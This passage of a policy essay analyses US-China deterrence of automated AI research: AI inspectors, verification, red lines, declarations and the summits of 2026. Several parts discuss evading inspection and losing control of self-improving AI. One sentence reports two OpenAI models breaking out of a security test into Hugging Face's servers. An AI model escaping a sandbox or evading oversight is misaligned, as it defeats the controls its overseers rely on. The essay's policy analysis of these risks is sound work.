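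Scher and colleagues thought it was much easier to verify that nobody was creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one wasn't doing dangerous work. They could set the second problem aside in their draft only while models were too weak to do much AI research by themselves, but June's models are strong enough to do so.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

To tell whether a data center is serving the public or developing AI, someone has to read what its AIs are working on. Those records contain customers' private conversations and the company's best research ideas, which would be valuable to a rival. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, explain that inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. Ideally, an inspection would reveal only whether the country complied.

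The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested might come close. Two governments would agree on a model and on the exact question it had to answer. They would install it on a sealed computer inside the data center, with access to the company's code and records. The model could send out only one word, "compliant" or "noncompliant", and technicians from both countries would then erase its memory.

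An inspector could find the research without reading every record. If 5% of the records concerned Anthropic's own AI research, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But April's sample would too, and some customers presumably use Claude for AI research, so the inspector would also have to work out who was making the decisions. A narrower question, such as whether a person had chosen each experiment above a certain size, would be easier to answer but also easier to evade.

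The company supplies the records, so it could leave some out or write others to mislead the inspector. Power measurements might reveal missing records if the chips had done more work than the records explained. China would also have to trust that an American company hadn't tampered with the inspector, and the United States would have to trust that the inspector wasn't leaking secrets. A verdict of "noncompliant" without an explanation would be a poor basis for using force, because a government could not show its allies the reasons for it or tell whether the inspector had made a mistake.

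AI models can already read code and records at this scale, but an AI inspector that both governments trust is still speculative. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves place AI-assisted verification in "the far future", in a passage that Jason Ross Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers. Arnold objects that progress toward superintelligence may pass critical thresholds before such tools exist.

### The cost of each mistake

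Arnold gives an example of a false alarm. China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotages it. China retaliates, and the mistake becomes a conflict. An attack on New Carlisle in April would cut off Claude's customers and wreck equipment worth tens of billions of dollars before the recursion it was meant to stop had begun.

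Even a very accurate observer would often mistake other data centers for one hosting a recursion. Epoch AI covers 99 large data centers. Suppose one of them is hosting a recursion, and a foreign intelligence agency judges each site correctly 97% of the time, matching Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy at the much easier task of identifying training. The agency would probably flag the right site and about three wrong ones.

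The opposite mistake would be to take the recursion in June for a repeat of what happened in April. If the recursion ran at ten times the normal pace and nobody noticed until September, Anthropic would have made two and a half years' worth of normal progress in three months. Its rival might then be too far behind to catch up. If Anthropic had lost control of its AIs, noticing in September might not help anyone.

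*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that better ways of telling data centers apart would protect those that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". New Carlisle already does more than that. A promise to spare any site that serves the public would also give every company a reason to serve some customers from the site where it does its most dangerous work. MIRI's draft avoids that incentive by protecting a site only if inspectors can verify how it uses its chips, regardless of how many customers it has. Inspectors don't yet have a reliable way to do so for June.

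## What Washington and Beijing have said, and what they could declare

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has publicly named an AI development that would make it act against the other's projects. The CNAS proposal to rehearse stopping China came from a think tank, not the government, and Chen Yixin's complaint about American hacking models contained no threat. Officials may have said more in private. In public, the two governments have talked mostly about keeping people in control of AI, and neither has said what it would do if the other failed to do so.

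### From July to November

President Xi Jinping set out the Chinese position at the World AI Conference in July, calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control (quoted in Zhang Hongshi 2026, *People's Daily*). Zhang, who heads a regional academy of social sciences, also wants a list of prohibited practices to mark out "safety red lines". These are rules for developers inside China, but if translated without that context, they could sound like a warning to the United States.

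A week after the conference, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article by Zhong Yan (2026) about an American accident. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong thought America's market-led approach had made such an accident likely, and urged countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others. Sabotaging a foreign laboratory would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

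Xi visited Washington for three days in September. He urged safeguards, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Each government could use the channel to ask about a worrying project before responding to it.

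They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same disagreement as in September. But the next day, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (NPR, quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses a similar phrase but doesn't list the guardrails.

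Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. He said competition between the two countries would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits how armies use AI, but a country could automate all of its AI research and still observe it.

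In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Beijing may have left out details that officials were still negotiating, but Washington would have trouble accusing China of breaking a limit that only American officials have described.

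The same account shows how Beijing words a deliberate warning. Xi told the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan and "avoid major disruptions to China-U.S. relations". He named the subject and hinted at a consequence, which he did not do on AI.

### "Intelligence explosion" in a Party journal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published the most alarming Chinese statement on AI so far. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. The same fear of losing control partly motivates MAIM.

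Readers disagree about how much authority the sentence has. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers read the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than a period of rapid progress.

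*Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence on November 27 and linked to the original, so someone at the journal evidently stood by the wording. Qing quotes Xi at several points but doesn't attribute this sentence to him. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of safety risks and human control without mentioning an explosion or human survival. The article is therefore good evidence that people can discuss this danger in the Party's most official pages, but weak evidence that the leadership has decided what to do about it.

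Even if the article did represent policy, it contains no red line. Qing argues that countries need to cooperate because the risks cross borders too quickly for any one of them to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja start from nearly the same danger but conclude that other states would be justified in disrupting a rival's recursion. An American analyst who knew their argument might read a threat of disruption into Qing's article, but Qing never makes one. Qing complains about other countries' export controls and exclusive clubs, not about the speed of American research.

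### A word that now covers all AI

On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order didn't change the legal definition. An American official who writes "Super Intelligence" therefore means AI of any kind, including spam filters.

At least one Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, treated the name change as branding and argued that it would do nothing about AI's disappointing effect on productivity, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But the new name makes it harder to draft a clear red line. If Washington announced that it would not accept Chinese "Super Intelligence", the statement could cover everything from a translation app to an AI that outperforms every human scientist.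 If Beijing warned against building superintelligence, American officials could take it as an objection to AI in general.

A careful reader of English can tell "Super Intelligence" from "superintelligence" by the capital letters and the space, but these are lost in speech and in Chinese. In Xinhua's longer Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng*. That is also the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that popularized the fear of an AI beyond human control. A reader could conclude that Trump had offered to work with China on that kind of AI.

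The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Eight weeks later, Xinhua used it only when reporting Trump's words. For Xi's, it used *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Trump said in November that they had discussed superintelligence but didn't define it, according to BigGo Finance. It isn't clear whether he meant machines far beyond human ability or the whole industry. A declaration would do better to avoid the word and describe the conduct it forbids.

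### Five choices

A government worried about a rival's automated research could handle the matter in several ways. The wording in the table is invented.

| Choice | What the government might say |
|---|---|
| Precise public line | "We will act if any laboratory trains a model with more than 10^26 operations outside agreed inspections." |
| Ambiguous public warning | "We will not stand by while AI research passes out of human hands." |
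| Private message | "We know what this laboratory plans to start in March. Please explain it before then." |
| Jointly agreed definition | "Both governments consider research unsupervised if no person chose the main experiments." |
| No declared trigger | Nothing, or "all options remain open" |

A private message can be the most specific of the five, because a government can mention a site or a date that it would never reveal in public. The rival can also comply without seeming to give in. But the rival government would have to tell its laboratories about the limit before they could obey it. Allies wouldn't know what the sender had promised to do, and the sender could deny having promised anything. A message that revealed what spies had learned might also help the rival find the spies.

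A joint definition would reduce arguments about what the words mean, but the two countries could still dispute what happened. Its main problem is that negotiating it could take too long. Qing notes that countries often spend years negotiating a technical standard. If research automation advances as quickly as it did at Anthropic in 2026, both countries could pass a stage of AI research before negotiators finish defining it.

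Neither the United States nor China has declared which rival AI projects would trigger a response. This silence has advantages that advocates of red lines usually understate. A government that declares no trigger can't be caught bluffing, doesn't tell its rival how far it can safely go, and keeps its options open while it learns what matters. The drawback is that the rival has no particular reason to avoid one kind of project more than another, and may learn what is intolerable only after a crisis has begun.

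### The case for vagueness

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need exact limits stated in advance. They recommend precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as ways to influence what a rival thinks it can get away with.

Hendrycks and Khoja's first example is cyberattack. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure with nuclear force, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja think none wants to test where the line is.

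The example only partly supports them. A blackout in Chicago would be obvious both to the rival that caused it and to everyone in the city. AI research has no equivalent, since a laboratory can drift into a recursion through a series of staffing decisions. Rivals have also done a good deal without crossing the vague line. In February 2024, American agencies disclosed that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organizations, apparently to prepare for disruption in a crisis. The threat may have prevented a blackout, but it didn't keep the hackers out of the systems they would need to cause one.

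The other example is law, where legislators often deliberately use vague words such as "reasonable", and people still adjust their behavior to them. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast this with tax law, which mostly avoids such words and is, in their view, particularly fragile. The comparison suits AI because a laboratory could find gaps in a FLOP limit much as companies find gaps in exact tax rules.

But a driver unsure what "reasonable care" means can ask a lawyer, who can look up thousands of decisions, and any dispute is heard by a judge who wasn't involved in the accident. A state accused of unreasonable AI research would have no precedents to consult, and its accuser would also be the judge. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend regular talks about how each government would respond to specific developments. These talks could provide some of the guidance that precedents give.

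Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as too vacuous a term for a red line. By the same standard, "Super Intelligence" in its new official sense is worse, because the United States and China have already built systems that fit the definition.

A hypothetical example shows how a vague red line can deter a rival earlier than a precise one. Suppose a rival plans to speed up its AI research from twice the normal pace to ten times, in eight equal steps. If it knows the line is at six times, it can take the first four steps without risk. If it knows only that the line is somewhere in that range, and thinks each step is equally likely to cross it, the first step carries a 12.5% risk, which might be enough to stop a cautious rival from starting. After four steps without a response, the risk of the next one rises to 25%.

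### Misreading, bluff and commitment

The same example is much less encouraging if the rival suspects a bluff. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that no response will come at any speed. The risk of the first step then falls to about 6%. After four steps without a response, the rival should put the chance of a bluff at 67%, and the risk of the fifth step is only about 8%. The rival can't tell whether a vague threat is real until somebody acts, so each month without a response makes it bolder, even if the government that made the threat is waiting for the line it has in mind.

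In an earlier essay for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr gave reasons to expect such doubt, and Mazarr repeats the main ones. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of a comprehensive attack isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for starting one. And a state that expects an attack has a reason to hurry, since it might reach superintelligence first and then be able to prevent the attack. The three writers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia.

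Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, but declaring a red line would still change how officials act on poor information. An ambiguous report about a Chinese laboratory, which would otherwise be left to analysts, would put officials under pressure to decide quickly whether China had crossed a line the president had publicly drawn.

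Translation adds to the risk of misreading. If Beijing warned that it could not ignore a *zhineng baofa* in the United States, American officials might argue over whether it meant runaway self-improvement or just a good year for AI companies. Officials who read it the first way would see a reason for talks about automated research, while to those who read it the second way it would sound like a demand that the United States stop competing.

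A precise line reduces that confusion but can commit a government to a response it no longer wants. Suppose Washington has promised to act if any Chinese laboratory lets AIs plan and train a new model. Its agencies then conclude, with 60% confidence, that a Chinese company that makes shopping assistants has done this. The president must either take a serious risk on weak evidence or publicly fail to keep the promise. Obama faced a similar choice after Ghouta, though with much better evidence.

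A government can make that trap less severe by promising only a small first step, such as demanding an explanation. It can carry out a small promise even when the evidence is poor, and doing so keeps its larger warnings believable.

### What a rival gets for holding back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also thought that MAIM was weak on assurance, the promise that restraint will be rewarded. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that the loss from halting one's AI development would be "essentially the same" as the loss from being attacked, because the state loses its program either way. A government in that position might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack.

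Suppose a government values a successful program at 100 and thinks it has a 30% chance of finishing despite the threat. Continuing is then worth 30 and halting is worth 0. An attack could also do further harm, such as wrecking equipment and causing an international crisis. If that harm comes to 20 on the same scale, continuing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, which is still better than halting.

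The objection somewhat overstates the losses from halting. A company that stops developing new models keeps its data centers and can go on selling access to its existing models, which it couldn't do if an attack destroyed the data centers. The losses from halting and from being attacked are much closer if the attack is covert sabotage that spoils a training run but leaves the buildings intact.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat as useful even against a rival that continues, and they also narrow what the rival has to give up. If the threat applies only to especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival can switch to safer ones and keep most of its program. If this restrained program is worth 40 and continuing is worth 16, the rival does better by restraining itself, provided it believes the promise to leave the restrained program alone. If it expects to get nothing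 when the promise is broken, it must think the promise has at least a 40% chance of being kept.

This is the better reply, and it relies mostly on the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Why should it be reassured by a promise that its restrained AI projects are safe? One answer is that a promise not to sabotage is easier to test. Every month without an attack is some evidence that it holds, and a state that feels cheated can resume its program, while a state that wrongly trusted a promise about superintelligence might be unable to recover.

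A rival would also want to know that its competitor was holding back. If China gave up automated research while American companies pursued it, China would avoid the risk of sabotage but almost certainly fall behind.

American policy in November 2026 offered little of this assurance. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. These restrictions may be justified on security grounds, but they don't depend on how cautiously Chinese laboratories behave, so Beijing couldn't get them lifted by promising to keep people in charge of its AI research.

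### Strategies without a threat to the rival's project

Two proposals from RAND researchers would protect the United States without threatening to disable anyone's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States try to get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

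Mazarr also uses the Cold War to argue that MAIM gets its nuclear model backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would restore the older logic by ensuring that each country could retaliate in many different ways against an attack that a superintelligence made possible. Each country would also protect its AI systems and stay roughly level with its rivals.

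Under Mazarr's plan, Washington's declaration would be a promise instead of a warning. Washington would pledge not to attack China's AI progress, give public assurances about its military posture, and show restraint in using its own new capabilities, so that China wouldn't expect the United States to subjugate it with them. The two governments could also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon.

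The attraction of having no red line is that nobody has to define a recursion or detect one in time to attack it, and rivals have no threshold to cross gradually. Bombing a Chinese data center also wouldn't prevent much of what Mazarr expects to go wrong, such as a lone attacker using a new pathogen or a model causing harm by itself.

Both strategies are better suited to the fear of domination than to that of losing control. Protected data centers and new defenses could help a country withstand a stronger rival, but they might not help much against a superintelligence that nobody controlled, which could threaten the country that built it and everyone else. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, but a country can do that work only on its own models unless its rival cooperates.

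His plan also depends on progress remaining gradual. He concedes that "this could all change" if a single, profound threshold appeared and one side saw strategic defeat coming. MAIM's supporters want a red line for that situation, and a government that had formally promised never to attack would then have to choose between keeping its promise and acting on its fear of defeat. The Rideout strategy is more flexible, since a government could strengthen its defenses first and decide later whether to add a narrow warning.

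### A declaration, word by word

Suppose the White House decided to issue such a warning and wanted it to be fair as well as firm. It might publish this:

> If any country lets AI develop more capable AI without meaningful human control, we will treat that as a threat to our security. We will first ask for an explanation, and we may take further measures if we do not receive a satisfactory one. American developers will observe the same limit, and we will not interfere with foreign projects that respect it.

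"Any country" includes allies, which is right if the danger is loss of control. But private companies do the research. If a Chinese company runs its models in rented data centers in Malaysia, the declaration doesn't specify which government is responsible.

The word "lets" covers negligence as well as intent, so Washington wouldn't need to prove what a foreign leader wanted. It is less clear whether a government "lets" something happen if its own companies have hidden it.

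Under Trump's order, an agency declaring a red line against AI developing more capable AI would have to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The Chinese version could then forbid *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") from developing more capable *chaoji zhineng*. A laboratory could reasonably conclude that the limit applied only to systems that were already superintelligent, and by the time such systems existed, the warning would be useless.

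Almost every new model is "more capable" than the last at something. Applying the phrase would require a test that both sides accept, and such tests stop distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. "Develop" is also vague. A coding assistant that repairs a training program has helped to develop the next model, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs notes. A red line that used the word could therefore treat work that many engineers consider ordinary as a threat to American security.

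The first sentence depends on the phrase "meaningful human control". Its one advantage is that Xi keeps using the words "human control" and American officials have accepted something close to them for military decisions. But neither government has explained what the words mean, so an official in Beijing and another in Washington could sincerely disagree about whether the same approval committee was in control.

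The second sentence is better. Asking for an explanation does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and the incident channel agreed in September is an obvious way to ask. The word "satisfactory" lets Washington judge the answer. "May take further measures" is vague about the response, but that matters less than being vague about the limit. Still, a rival that has heard similar phrases before might not be impressed.

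The promise that *"American developers will observe the same limit"* would need a law or binding agreements with companies, and the president warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Without a law or such agreements, Beijing would see a limit on China alone. *"We will not interfere"* leaves unclear whether tightening chip export controls counts as interference. If it does, Washington would probably have broken its promise already. If it doesn't, China's only reward for restraint would be the absence of sabotage.

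A narrower declaration could avoid some of these difficulties by making the refusal to explain the trigger:

> If we ask how people supervise AI research at a named laboratory, and its government does not admit agreed inspectors within 30 days, we will suspend technology licenses for that laboratory and consider further measures. We will admit inspectors to American laboratories on the same terms.

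Both governments would know when the 30 days had passed and whether the laboratory had let inspectors in. Nobody would have to prove that research was fully automated before the first penalty applied, and the laboratory could avoid the penalty without giving up its work. But a government could cheat in small steps, for instance by admitting the inspectors to one floor of one building on day 29. Thirty days is also a long time if the suspicion is correct, because research running at ten times the normal pace would make about ten months of ordinary progress in that time. And the threat of losing a license means little to a laboratory that doesn't have one or no longer wants it. Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could still buy with a license.

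Washington would find it harder to keep the promise in the last sentence than to carry out the threat. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, could not publish most of its best evidence, and inspectors acceptable to Beijing would want to see at least as much as METR did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could ask their officials to start with the smaller question of what a person must have read, understood and decided for both governments to agree that a human was in control.
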